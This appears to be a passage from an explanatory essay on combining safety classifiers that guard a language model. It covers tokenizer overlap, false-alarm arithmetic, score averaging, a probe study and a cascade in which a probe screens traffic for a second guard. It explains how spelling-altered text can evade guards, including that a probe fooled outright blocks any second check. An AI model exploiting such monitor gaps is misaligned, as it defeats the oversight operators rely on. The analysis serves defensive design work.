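| 0.5 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |

The two correlations can differ. Ideally, the guards would miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms. Using different tokenizers probably reduces the overlap in both misses and false alarms. In the earlier example of "Who was Jack Teagarden?", a guard whose tokenizer splits "garden" from the surname could raise a false alarm that a WordPiece guard would avoid, and the pair would still block the question.

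For a service that processes a million harmless messages a day, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent means 10,000 more wrongly blocked messages. If that is too many, the operator has to raise both guards' thresholds. Suppose the false alarms don't overlap, so each guard's rate has to fall to 0.5 percent to keep the total at 1 percent, and each guard then misses 30 percent of altered texts. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 9 percent, much less than the 20 percent a single guard misses. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5 percent, which is almost no improvement over a single guard.

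Averaging the two guards' raw scores blocks fewer messages than letting either guard block a message on its own. If one guard receives an altered word only as fragments and scores the text −1, while the other recognizes the word and scores the text +3, the average is +1, or a probability of 73 percent, and the service blocks the text. The question about Jack Teagarden gets through because its scores of +2 and −6 average to −2, although one guard flagged it. Averaging catches altered text only if the guard that misses it gives a score near zero, because a strongly negative score can outweigh the other guard's positive one.

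Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging their probe with the Haiku-based guard stopped more attacks than either did alone, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Averaging two separate guards helped less. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well. Since both classifiers probably received the same tokens, this is better evidence for combining different kinds of guard than for combining different tokenizers.

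A probe and a small Unigram encoder would be a natural pair for guarding against spelling changes. The probe reads the protected model's internal representation of the text, and the encoder is more likely to receive familiar words intact. Both take little compute to run. There appears to be no published test of this pair, or of any two guards chosen for their different tokenizers.

The order in which a service runs the two guards also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the second guard, which uses more compute. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. This saves most of the second guard's compute, but the second guard never receives a text that the probe classifies as harmless, so a second tokenizer can't help if a spelling change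 fools the probe completely. To benefit from the difference between two tokenizers, a service would have to run both guards on every message or set the first one to pass on anything even slightly suspicious.
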